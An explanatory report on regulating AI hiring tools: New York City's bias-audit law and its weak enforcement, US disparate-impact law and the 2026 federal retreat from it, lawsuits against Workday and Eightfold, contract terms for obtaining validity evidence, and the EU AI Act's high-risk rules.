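| Tool B, top 200 | 117 | 83 | 0.71 |

Tool A's audit would show perfect equality between men and women, even though a man has a 15 percent chance of an invitation and a woman has a 5 percent chance. If the scores follow bell curves, this happens when men's scores are spread about 1.6 times as widely as women's. Men then fill most of the top 200 and most of the bottom 200, which a comparison at the median doesn't show.

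Such a large difference in spread would be unusual. With Tool B, men's and women's scores are equally spread, and the men's average is only a fifth of a standard deviation higher. Its published ratio would satisfy the four-fifths rule, but the ratio among the people invited would not.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report group differences at every level of the score, because employers set their own cut-offs. Even without a change in the law, a buyer can give the auditor its actual cut-off and ask for a second set of ratios, or calculate them itself from a list of each candidate's score and group.

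### Few employers publish audits

In October and November 2023, Wright's team had 155 students at Cornell University look for audits and notices as a job seeker might. The students searched 391 employers' websites for up to 30 minutes each, and the researchers checked their findings. Eighteen employers had published an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

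The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may have used no such software, or may have given a recruiter's opinion as much weight as the score. Others may have sent notices by email or put the audit where the students didn't look. Some may have ignored the law. An outsider can't tell these cases apart, which Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Researchers therefore can't calculate how many employers fail to comply, although they can count those that do.

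The researchers also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that completed the survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two others sent audits that the students had missed.

The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the result may not hold for shops or warehouses. But Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year without that restriction and found audits for only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies.

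Published audits may be skewed toward favorable results. In the Cornell study, only nine of 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, violate that rule. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't publish it. Another employer took down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

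The law can give employers a financial motive to withhold a bad audit, because a discrimination case that used it as evidence might cost them far more than the city's penalty. Wright and colleagues stress that they can't prove employers reason this way.

### What 116 audits contained

Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one position. Two of the six researchers worked for the American Civil Liberties Union, a campaign group, and the team published its data and code so others could check the results.

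In the larger collection, 53 percent of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is a share of audits, while the Cornell study's nine in 386 is a share of ratios. That study's 13 different reports had about 30 ratios each, so many reports will contain a low ratio even if low ratios are rare. All the low ratios in the larger collection involved race or ethnicity, either alone or combined with sex.

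Some audits contained basic errors. In 54 percent, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which should be impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. The researchers couldn't identify the job in 62 percent of audits. In 86 percent, they couldn't identify the date when the employer started using the tool, although the law requires that date.

Missing demographic data is a bigger problem. Applicants often decline to give their sex or ethnicity, and the city doesn't let auditors guess it from names or with software, so auditors leave these applicants out of the ratios. This happened in 83 percent of audits, and in several the applicants left out far outnumbered those counted.

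To see how much this could matter, the researchers asked what would happen if everyone with missing data belonged to one group. For a group with *n* known applicants, of whom *s* advanced, and *x* applicants of unknown group, the selection rate must then lie between these limits:

*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

In the earlier example, 40 of 100 women advanced. Suppose another 20 applicants didn't state their sex, and all of them were women. If none of the 20 advanced, the women's rate would be 40/120, or 0.33. If all 20 advanced, it would be 60/120, or 0.5. With the men's rate unchanged at 0.5, the published ratio would be 0.8, but the true ratio could be as low as 0.67 or as high as 1.0.

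When the researchers applied this method to the audits that gave the number of unknowns, 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If these applicants were divided among the groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28 percent. These figures don't show that the tools had adverse impact, but they do show how often a reassuring ratio depends on applicants whose group the auditor didn't know.

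An auditor could reduce the uncertainty by reporting how many applicants whose demographics are unknown advanced, though the law doesn't require this. Employers could also explain to applicants why they ask for demographic information and keep that information from recruiters.

### One audit for many employers

An auditor may combine data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they hired for different kinds of jobs. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection allows an employer to rely on such an audit if the employer contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time.

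Pooling employers' data gives the auditor more applicants and so more precise ratios, but it can hide a problem at one company. Suppose ten employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. At nine of them, the tool advances 50 men and 50 women. At the tenth, it advances 50 men and 20 women, a ratio of 0.4. The combined figures are 500 of 1,000 men and 470 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.94, and all ten employers can publish it. The pymetrics records showed the same effect, with acceptable ratios overall but adverse impact in some positions.

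Different employers may publish results from the same audit without readers knowing it. Gerchick and colleagues found identical figures in reports from different employers, and concluded that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had probably published results from the same analyses of HireVue tools. The law allows this in principle, but it was often impossible to tell how much of the data came from the employer named on the report.

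If there isn't enough real data, the auditor may use test data, for which the city has set no standards. About 16 percent of the reports used test data. In one of those, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

The rule on first use matters most to a buyer. A vendor can present an audit at the product demonstration, and the buyer can start using the tool based on that audit, although none of the applicants in it applied to the buyer. Before accepting such an audit, the buyer should ask which jobs the applicants applied for, how many employers supplied data and what the ratios were at each employer. A vendor that wants to keep its clients' names confidential can label them A, B and C.

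### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The employer is responsible for making sure an audit takes place, but the vendor may arrange it. Either way, a company with an interest in a good result usually chooses and pays the auditor.

The city's rules bar people from auditing a tool if they work for the employer or the vendor, have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or have a direct financial interest in either company. The audit fee evidently doesn't count as a direct financial interest, or no paid auditor would qualify. The city keeps no list of approved auditors.

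Financial auditing has the same difficulty. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on how to organise independent AI audits, cites research in which accountants did worse audits for clients willing to buy other services from them later. The paper also criticises an audit of pymetrics in which the company helped to frame the auditors' questions. It faults New York's proposal for not specifying how employers should select and vet an auditor.

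The market for bias audits is small. Gerchick's team found 11 auditing organisations, and three of them, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, produced more than half of the reports. An auditor known for harsh findings could lose work to its competitors. This doesn't show that any of these companies softened its results, and calculating the ratios requires less judgement than auditing a company's accounts.

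The auditor still makes choices that affect the ratios. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, observe that the city's rules largely let auditors decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor could use data from a favourable period, for instance, as long as the summary explains the choice. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their auditing company, Eticas, built for these audits. They include the reliability of the data, which automation cannot fix, among the problems that lawmakers elsewhere should address.

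### Advertising the results

Vendors can use an audit to sell their product. Gerchick and colleagues quote a vendor claiming that its audit ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The public version of that audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. Another audit used only test data and presented its results as traffic lights, all of them green.

One auditor gave tools a "pass" on various standards even when most applicants' demographic data was missing. The researchers found no published case of that auditor failing a tool. The law sets no pass mark, so a buyer who sees "passed" should ask who wrote the standard.

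Early news reports said that companies would have to prove their software was free from racial and gender bias, but the law only requires them to publish some ratios. It also doesn't cover age or disability, although older and disabled applicants face discrimination too.

### Employers that gave up their tools

Some employers responded to the law by using less AI. In Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*, Michael Schulman, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, said people had told him they were abandoning AI tools. One employer told the Cornell researchers that it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City.

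These are a few accounts, and nobody has counted how many employers did the same. The effect on applicants is also unclear. Schulman's clients worried that without AI they would reach fewer people outside their usual networks, particularly in finance, where firms have often recruited through alumni associations and word of mouth. The law doesn't require a bias audit of recruiters' own decisions, so an employer that switches from software to recruiters may end up with larger gaps between groups and publish nothing about them.

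An employer can also keep the software and reduce its official weight so that the law no longer applies. This could be an improvement if recruiters make their own judgments. In the experiments by Cowgill and by Wilson and colleagues, however, people tended to follow the software's recommendations, so a score that officially counts for half may count for more in practice.

### The Comptroller's audit of the city

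In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, summarizes the audit in detail. Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but DLA Piper reports the same main findings.

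The city reviewed 32 companies that had published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of the audits, the data and methods, the independence of the auditors, and the way companies had posted the results. The comparison does not cover companies that published no audit.

The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline to test it, 75 percent of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer.

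Even a perfect hotline would help only applicants who know that software assessed them. The city asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool. The worst violations are the hardest to report, because an applicant whose employer never sent a notice will rarely know either one.

In its reply, the department said there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, check whether employers renew their audits each year and consult the city's technology office. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

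A lack of complaints is poor evidence of compliance when most test complaints were misdirected. The department's defence still has some merit, since a potential violation is not a proven one and the law does not cover some employers.

### Enforcement in 2026

The department has since gained more money and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) appeared in November, ten months after he took the job. The law firm expects more aggressive enforcement, helped by extra staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. It also warns about enforcement on prices, subscriptions and chatbots, which may leave investigators less time for hiring software. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation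 and protections* reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws.

Employers' duties seem unchanged. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (August 2026) still describes an annual audit, a public summary and a notice to applicants. It warns employers not to mistake quiet enforcement for low risk. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how these tools affect employees, which could lead to changes.

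### Disclosure as a first step

The best argument for Local Law 144 is that employers and vendors disclosed much less before it. Raghavan and colleagues had to search marketing pages for any mention of bias or validation. Anyone can now read selection rates for dozens of products and compare them with the vendors' claims. Researchers found the errors in the 116 audits only because the law had made those audits public.

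The law can also change what happens inside a company. Wright and colleagues criticize the law, but they think its most promising effect is making employers stop and record results, discuss what their tools do and consider whether they need them. Paradox.ai, a vendor of recruiting software, told Columbia News Service that many clients had contacted it with concerns after the law took effect. A buyer who asks a vendor for selection rates may then ask what the scores predict.

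Several improvements would take little effort. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers send every audit to the city, which would post them all on one public website, and that each audit identify the version of the tool. Wright's team would apply the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. That would remove the easiest way to avoid the law and much of the uncertainty about who complies.

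Adding validity evidence would take more work, but employers already collect some of the data when they audit a scoring tool on their own applicants. The audit requires the applicants' scores and, where known, their sex and ethnicity. An employer that keeps this file and later adds performance ratings for the people it hires has the data for a validation study. The city could start by adding one line to the published summary for the employer to state whether a validation study exists, for which job, and what correlation it found.

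## Discrimination law, lawsuits and contracts in the United States

New York City's rules let an employer publish a bias audit without evidence that the tool's scores relate to the job. Under federal discrimination law, an employer may have to produce that evidence, but usually only after applicants have shown that the tool screens out one group at a higher rate than another.

### How a discrimination case reaches the question of validity

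Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court extended the law beyond intentional discrimination. The company had required a high-school education or a pass in a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to success in the job, and both disadvantaged Black applicants and employees. The Court ruled against the company even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Justice Department recounts this history in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an Office of Legal Counsel opinion that criticises how agencies have applied the law since.

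Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991. A case that goes to trial now has three steps:

1. The applicants must show that a particular practice causes a disparity between groups.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicants can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity.

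Suppose the call centre's interview software passes 400 of 1,000 White applicants (40 percent) and 120 of 500 Black applicants (24 percent). Applicants who sue must show that the software caused that gap. If the company also rejects everyone without two years' experience, they must separate the software's effect from the effect of that rule. The company must then justify using the software. Its best evidence would be its own validation study, which found a correlation of 0.25 between scores and performance.

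The third step may matter more for software than it did for paper tests, because a vendor can train many versions of a model. If another version predicts performance equally well and passes 34 percent of Black applicants, the company will struggle to explain why it kept the first. But showing that two versions are equally effective requires validity evidence for both, and the vendor usually controls the models needed for the comparison.

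White applicants and men can bring the same kind of claim, as the Office of Legal Counsel stresses. This could matter for language models, because those in Castleman and colleagues' study chose White men least often among equally qualified applicants.

### No disparity, no duty to validate

Because the disparity comes first, an employer's legal position depends on the gap between groups before it depends on whether the tool works.

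| | No disparity between groups | Disparity between groups |
|---|---|---|
| The tool predicts performance | The employer has nothing to justify | The employer must justify the tool, and can probably keep it unless there is an equally effective alternative |
| The tool predicts nothing | The employer has nothing to justify | The employer should lose if applicants sue and the court examines the evidence |

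An employer can reject thousands of suitable people on a meaningless score without breaking Title VII, provided the score has no adverse impact on a protected group and the employer isn't using it to discriminate intentionally. The Uniform Guidelines likewise generally require validity evidence only when a selection procedure has adverse impact, so a product that a vendor truthfully calls "compliant" may still be worthless.

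An applicant with one rejection email can't calculate selection rates, so a disparity between groups can go unmeasured. But failing to compare the groups doesn't legally protect an employer if someone later calculates the rates.

Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, an applicant can challenge a test that screens them out because of a disability, even without group statistics, and the employer must then show that the test is job-related. Under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects people aged 40 and over, an employer can defend a disparity by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. This is easier to prove than business necessity, so an age case may require less validity evidence than a race case.

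### The case against the Uniform Guidelines

Four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines in 1978 to explain how an employer could justify a test. The guidelines treat a procedure with adverse impact as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it as they describe. They are the agencies' interpretation of Title VII and predate its 1991 amendments.

The federal government began to abandon that reading in April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to stop using disparate impact as far as possible. The EEOC has also deleted its guidance on measuring the adverse impact of hiring software, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In February 2026 the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, asked the Justice Department whether the agency's rules on disparate impact were constitutional. On 9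 June the department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, answered that they were not.

The Office of Legal Counsel's constitutional argument is that an employer who can be liable for a racial gap it never intended will be tempted to adjust its decisions by race until the gap disappears. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which White firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, did better than others on a promotion exam, and the city had to choose between risking a disparate-impact suit and throwing out the results because of race. The office argues that nearly every hiring method produces a gap between some groups, so this pressure applies almost everywhere.

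The office would therefore treat disparate impact only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination. It makes three corrections:

- Employment practices count as job-related unless they are irrational or arbitrary. An employer has to show only that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid business purpose.
- Applicants must show from the start of the case that the specific practice caused the gap.
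- Applicants must prove that an alternative would have less impact and work equally well, taking its cost into account. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

The opinion also criticizes the guidelines as too burdensome. It counts 34 "essential" documentation items for a criterion validity study, 25 for construct validity and 19 for content validity, and it quotes a law professor who says typical employers find them "incomprehensible". On this view, the cost of validation discourages employers from trying new methods, and lawsuits over whether a study is good enough cost even more.

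### How strong is the argument?

The complaint about burden has some merit for a small employer, which may have neither a psychologist nor enough hires for a study. But the count of 34 items overstates the burden. One item is the name and telephone number of a contact person, and others, such as the dates of the study and the makeup of the sample, are facts any competent researcher would record anyway.

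The argument about incentives is more serious, but *Ricci* also suggests that evidence of validity gives an employer a lawful reason to keep a test that produces a gap between groups. The Supreme Court ruled against New Haven partly because the exam was job-related and the city had no strong reason to expect that it would lose a disparate-impact case. An employer without evidence of validity has more to fear from a lawsuit, and so more reason to manipulate the test's results.

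SIOP, the professional body for psychologists who specialise in selection, has objected on similar grounds. ERE reports that it warned that rescinding the guidelines could weaken hiring on merit and unsettle the standards employers use to defend their decisions. These psychologists earn money from validation, but the objection holds regardless, because an employer that never compares scores with performance can't tell whether it is hiring on merit.

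Kalpana Kotagal, the only EEOC commissioner appointed by a Democrat, had already denounced the agency's new enforcement plan, which prioritizes intentional discrimination. She pointed to the growing use of AI tools that can contain "inherent biases", according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Her objection applies particularly well to software because a model can produce a large gap between groups that nobody at the vendor or the employer intended, so a search for intent may find nothing.

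The presumption that selection procedures are job-related would matter most to buyers of AI tools. The opinion's examples include aptitude tests, SAT scores and high-school graduation requirements, a list that resembles the two requirements the Supreme Court struck down in *Griggs*. Researchers have studied aptitude tests for a century, so there is evidence behind a presumption in their favour, but a new résumé score has no such record. Yet if courts accepted the opinion, a vendor's plausible claim that its software compares applicants' skills with the job advertisement might be all the evidence an employer needed, even if the tool passed one group at half the rate of another.

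### What had changed by December 2026

The Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate Impact Guidelines Violate Constitution* presents the opinion as a step in carrying out the executive order. Other agencies then began changing their rules.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The Office of Legal Counsel calls the EEOC's guidelines unlawful | Federal agencies |
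| Early July | The EEOC lists plans to rescind the guidelines and their record-keeping rules | Nobody until the EEOC completes the rules |
| 31 July | The federal personnel office removes references to the guidelines from its rules | Federal agencies when they hire |
| October | The EEOC's proposed rescission is under White House review | Nobody until the EEOC completes it |

The rule from the personnel office, OPM, doesn't change private employers' duties, because OPM doesn't oversee their hiring. OPM says that federal employment practices must still be job-related, professionally developed and based on sound job analysis, which is more than a reader of the June opinion might expect the rule to keep. Those requirements apply whether or not there is a gap between groups. A federal agency that buys a scoring tool therefore still needs to connect it with the job, even while the government tells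 private employers that the law requires much less of them.

The EEOC plans two separate rules, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements, Selection Procedures* (2026). One would rescind the parts of the guidelines that interpret Title VII, including those on validation. The other would end the duty to keep records of how selection procedures affect different groups. The EEOC also plans to stop collecting yearly reports on the makeup of employers' workforces.

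The record-keeping change could matter more than the loss of the validation standards. According to Seyfarth, the record-keeping rules and the yearly reports have together given employers the legal basis for asking applicants their race and sex. An employer that stops asking can't calculate selection rates for each group, and applicants who sue will find it harder to prove a disparity. Because a disparity triggers the duty to justify a tool, employers with fewer records would less often have to show that their tools work.

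Law360's report on the White House review described the EEOC as close to withdrawing the guidelines. The EEOC does not appear to have issued a final rescission as of 6 December 2026, so the guidelines seem to remain in force for private employers. The agency is still clearly moving towards withdrawal. In October it voted to rescind separate guidance on arrest and conviction records, which the Office of Legal Counsel had also criticised.

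### What the agencies cannot change

Disparate impact liability is part of Title VII, which an agency can't repeal. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) says that the June opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still be liable. The firm expects defendants to try the opinion's arguments in court. A judge may accept them, reject them or decide a case without reaching the constitutional question.

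For now, the EEOC is unlikely to investigate a tool because of unequal pass rates alone. An applicant must still file a complaint with the agency before suing under Title VII, but can go to court after the agency closes the file. Without an investigation, applicants lose the help of a public agency with the power to demand records. They will need lawyers willing to pay for statistical experts, which favours large cases against companies whose software has processed many applications.

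For the same reason, Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) warns that the opinion does not free employers to stop monitoring selection tools. The opinion also does not address age claims, because the Constitution treats age differently from race. An employer that stopped monitoring because of the opinion would be unprepared for an age claim, the kind that has gone furthest against an AI hiring vendor.

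### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley is an African American man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use software from Workday, a large supplier of applicant-tracking systems, and that all of them rejected him. One of those jobs allegedly matched the work he was already doing on contract for Hewlett Packard. Another company received his application at 12:55 a.m. and rejected it less than an hour later. Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers.

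His complaint alleges that Workday's tools disadvantage applicants by race, age and disability. It also alleges that the tools learn from employers' existing staff and past preferences, and that some applications included personality tests on which people with depression are likely to do worse. A fast rejection at night suggests automation, but a simple rule about qualifications could produce one as easily as a biased model could.

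Workday first argued that discrimination law doesn't apply to a software vendor. Judge Lin (2024), in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday may be acting as its customers' agent if they let its software reject applicants or decide who moves forward. Federal law defines "employer" to include an employer's agents, and employers can't escape liability by handing a traditional function such as hiring to somebody else. Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency and found that Mobley had not plausibly alleged intentional discrimination.

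According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the agency theory depends on the software contributing something of its own, such as a score. If an employer used a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and ignored the older ones, the maker of the spreadsheet would not be liable. Workday would not be liable either if its software only applied criteria that the employer had chosen.

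Vendors want their software to seem intelligent enough to find the best people when they are selling it, but in court it is safer for them to describe a neutral tool that follows the customer's instructions. Workday told the court that it does not "recommend, screen out, or otherwise assess or predict applicants' likelihood of success". The judge noted that Workday's website advertised AI-driven "job recommendations" and that its Candidate Skills Match feature rates applicants "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". If a vendor tells a court that it doesn't predict applicants' success, a buyer might reasonably ask what its ratings are for.

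The May 2025 order let Mobley invite other people aged 40 and over to join the age claim if they had applied through Workday's platform since 24 September 2020, were scored, sorted, ranked or screened by its AI, and did not receive a recommendation. Workday said that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, and that the group could include hundreds of millions of people. The judge replied that the definition would narrow the number and that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to withhold notice.

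Mobley needed little proof at this stage. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California compared the standard to asking whether the claims are plausible, and said that Workday can try to break up the group after both sides have exchanged evidence. Workday will have substantial arguments then, because employers can switch the AI features on or off, the effects may differ from one company to another, and some applicants lacked the minimum qualifications. The judge held that none of this prevented a common case about whether the system as a whole disadvantages older people.

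The court made several further rulings in 2026:

- On 6 March, Judge Lin held that the federal age law covers applicants as well as employees. HR Dive reports that she dismissed some California claims and one plaintiff's disability claim, but let the plaintiffs try again. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, sums up the order as "not much, carry on".
- On 22 June, she allowed the revised California and disability claims. She also struck out a new race claim by an Asian American plaintiff and a theory about Workday's hiring of its own staff, because the plaintiffs had not had permission to add them.
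- In July, she refused to let Workday appeal immediately against the ruling on the age law, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

The June ruling could expose vendors to more liability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under California law a vendor can be directly liable for what it does on an employer's behalf, whether or not the employer is liable. The plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, so the state's law may protect applicants who live elsewhere.

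None of these rulings found that Workday's software discriminates or examined whether its scores predict job performance. Applicants don't have to disprove validity to start a disparate-impact case. Validity would come up only if they proved a disparity and Workday had to justify the tools. If the parties settle before then, as companies often do, the most prominent lawsuit about AI hiring could end without anyone in court comparing the scores with job performance.

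### The Eightfold case

In January 2026, job seekers sued Eightfold AI, whose software scores applicants for employers, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The Act regulates companies that collect information about people and sell reports on them to lenders, landlords or employers, and claims under it don't depend on discrimination. The case is *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*).

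The plaintiffs claim that Eightfold compiles "dossiers" on applicants from sources such as social media and uses them to predict success, without telling the applicants, asking for their consent or letting them dispute the information. Eightfold has publicly denied scraping social media, and ERE emphasises that the allegations are unproven.

The legal dispute is about whether such a score is a "consumer report". If it is, an employer must get applicants' permission and tell them in writing that it will obtain one. Before rejecting an applicant because of the report, the employer must give them a copy. The company that produced the report must use reasonable procedures to keep it accurate and must investigate complaints about errors.

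The plaintiffs' comparison with a background check is strongest if Eightfold adds outside information to an application, because a background check also gives the employer information from a third party, which may contain errors the applicant doesn't know about. The comparison is weaker if the software only processes what the applicant sent to that employer. Eightfold could then say that it supplies a tool for reading applications, much as a spreadsheet company supplies a tool for sorting them. The factual dispute over where Eightfold gets its information may therefore affect the legal dispute, although a court could also decide that an outside company's evaluation of an applicant counts as a report wherever the information came from.

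A win for the plaintiffs would affect even tools that Title VII doesn't restrict, because applicants would not have to show a gap between groups. But it would give applicants a right to see and correct information, not a right to a valid assessment. A dossier could state correctly that an applicant had four jobs in six years, and the software could still be wrong to infer that she would make a poor nurse. The suit therefore doesn't require a court to decide whether Eightfold's scores predict anything, and no reported ruling has decided that question.

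Disclosure could still help produce that evidence. If thousands of applicants received their scores and the data behind them, researchers could check whether the same person gets consistent results. Applicants who learned that a low score was based on someone else's employment record could have the mistake corrected, which would remove one source of error.

### How contracts divide the risk

Few buyers will wait for the courts to settle who is responsible. The buyer and the vendor can agree in their contract who pays if something goes wrong, but the contract can't take away an applicant's right to sue either of them.

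Software contracts commonly start with a disclaimer that the vendor supplies the product "as is", promises no particular result and makes the customer responsible for every hiring decision. The vendor may have promised better hires in a sales presentation, but the contract typically replaces all earlier statements. A buyer who relied on that promise should therefore have it written into the contract, where the vendor's lawyers will review it closely.

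An indemnity is one party's promise to cover the other's losses from certain claims. Its value depends on its exceptions and on any cap on the vendor's liability. Suppose the call centre pays $60,000 a year for its interview software, the vendor agrees to cover discrimination claims caused by the score, and a general clause limits the vendor's liability to one year's fees. If the call centre settles a lawsuit for $500,000, the vendor pays at most $60,000 and the call centre pays the rest, which is at least $440,000.

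A contract can also require the customer to cover the vendor's losses from claims about how the customer used the software. Since *Mobley*, vendors have more reason to ask for this and to write that the customer chooses all the criteria, because that wording supports comparing the software to a spreadsheet. An employer that switched on a score and left the default settings shouldn't sign a statement that it designed the selection method.

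An indemnity does little to produce validity evidence, because a vendor that thinks lawsuits are unlikely can offer one without testing its product. Buyers who want to know whether a tool works need a contract that requires the vendor to give them that information.

Clauses about data often make that harder. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Workday's customer contracts bar the company from looking at applicants' confidential personal data, except under a court order. The clause protects applicants' privacy, but it also means Workday needs a customer's permission to use that customer's data to compare scores with job performance. A buyer that wants a study has to allow one explicitly, with limits on who sees the data and for how long.

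### Terms that would produce validity evidence

ERE advises recruiters to write audit, disclosure and data-access rights into their contracts. The clauses below are one way to apply that advice to a tool that scores applicants. A lawyer would have to adapt them to the product and to state law.

| Term | Possible wording | What the buyer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | "Schedule A lists the jobs for which the Vendor offers the Score and the outcome the Score predicts." | A claim that a study can test |
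| Past studies | "The Vendor has given the Customer every validation study of the Score, whatever its result." | The failures as well as the best case study |
| Data access | "The Customer may export each applicant's Score, its date and the model version, including for rejected applicants." | The data for its own study |
| Research permission | "The Vendor may use Scores and performance ratings to validate the Score, and for no other purpose." | A study without giving the vendor free use of the data |
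| Model changes | "The Vendor gives 60 days' notice of any change that could alter a Score, and rescores the Customer's test file with both versions." | A warning, and a comparison before the change |
| Independent audit | "A psychologist chosen by the Customer may inspect the validation records and must keep them confidential." | A check by somebody the vendor didn't choose |
| Local study | "The Customer withholds 20 percent of the fee until the parties complete the study in Schedule B." | A reason for the vendor to finish the work |
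| Exit | "The Customer may leave without charge if that study finds an uncorrected correlation below 0.10." | A way out of a tool that doesn't work |

The clause on past studies is the easiest to comply with and perhaps the most revealing. A vendor with good evidence only has to send files, while one that has never run a study has to admit it or sign a false statement. A signed false statement would give the buyer a much stronger legal claim than a sales pitch that the product didn't live up to.

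The exit clause needs to state a sample size as well as a minimum correlation. With performance ratings for 200 people, a tool with no validity would show a correlation below 0.10 about 92 percent of the time, and a tool with a true correlation of 0.25 would do so only about 1.5 percent of the time. With 50 people, the tool with no validity would reach 0.10 about a quarter of the time, and the valid one would fall short about one time in seven. The employer also has to keep the scores out of its hiring decisions during the study, or agree on a correction beforehand. Otherwise low scorers would be missing from the data, which could push a valid tool's correlation below the limit.

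A vendor can fairly refuse to guarantee that new staff will perform well, because it doesn't control the customer's managers, their ratings or the job. It should still disclose its own studies, name the model version and announce changes, because it does control those. The contract can protect the vendor by setting a deadline for the employer to supply its ratings and releasing the withheld fee if the employer misses it.

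If the call centre switches vendors after two years and loses the old scores, it also loses the evidence it has been collecting and can't answer a lawsuit about those applicants. The contract should give the call centre a complete copy of the scores in an ordinary file format. It should also require the vendor to keep the old model available, or to rescore a final set of applications before shutting it down.

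A large employer can negotiate most of these terms, while a firm with ten employees will probably have to accept a standard contract. Public agencies have a better opportunity than either, because they can put the terms in the tender before anyone bids. In Montana's tender, for example, the state could turn to the next bidder if the winner refused a material requirement, so a clause on validity evidence would have applied to all 16 companies while they were still competing. A small firm can ask its trade association to negotiate a shared contract. If that fails, it can email the vendor to ask for every validation study and keep the reply.

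## Laws written for automated hiring

A buyer can require validity evidence in a contract, but applicants have no contract with the vendor and depend on the law. The European Union and several US states have written rules for automated decisions, including hiring decisions. Most require someone to disclose, document or supervise the software. None plainly requires a vendor or employer to show that a tool's scores predict job performance before the tool rejects anyone, although two come close.

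### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes most hiring software as high-risk. Vendors may still sell it, but they and their customers must meet detailed requirements. The category covers systems that place targeted job advertisements, filter applications or evaluate candidates, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial site.

The Act exempts some systems that do only minor work, such as a narrow procedural task. The European Commission says in a published example about candidate matching that software does not qualify just because it only makes recommendations, since those recommendations affect which candidates employers see.

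The company that develops the tool, which the Act calls the provider, has most of the duties. It has them wherever it is based, as long as it sells in the EU, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The main ones are:

- The software must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the vendor must declare that level and the measure it used in the instructions for use.
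- The training and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative. The vendor must check them for bias and consider what they are supposed to measure.
- The technical documentation must state what the system is designed to optimise and include signed, dated test reports.
- The design must allow people to oversee the system and overrule it.

The documentation should show whether a vendor trained its software to predict recruiters' decisions instead of job performance, which is important for judging validity. But the vendor has to show the full file only to the authorities. It also assesses its own compliance, and no outside body has to check the file before a recruitment tool goes on sale.

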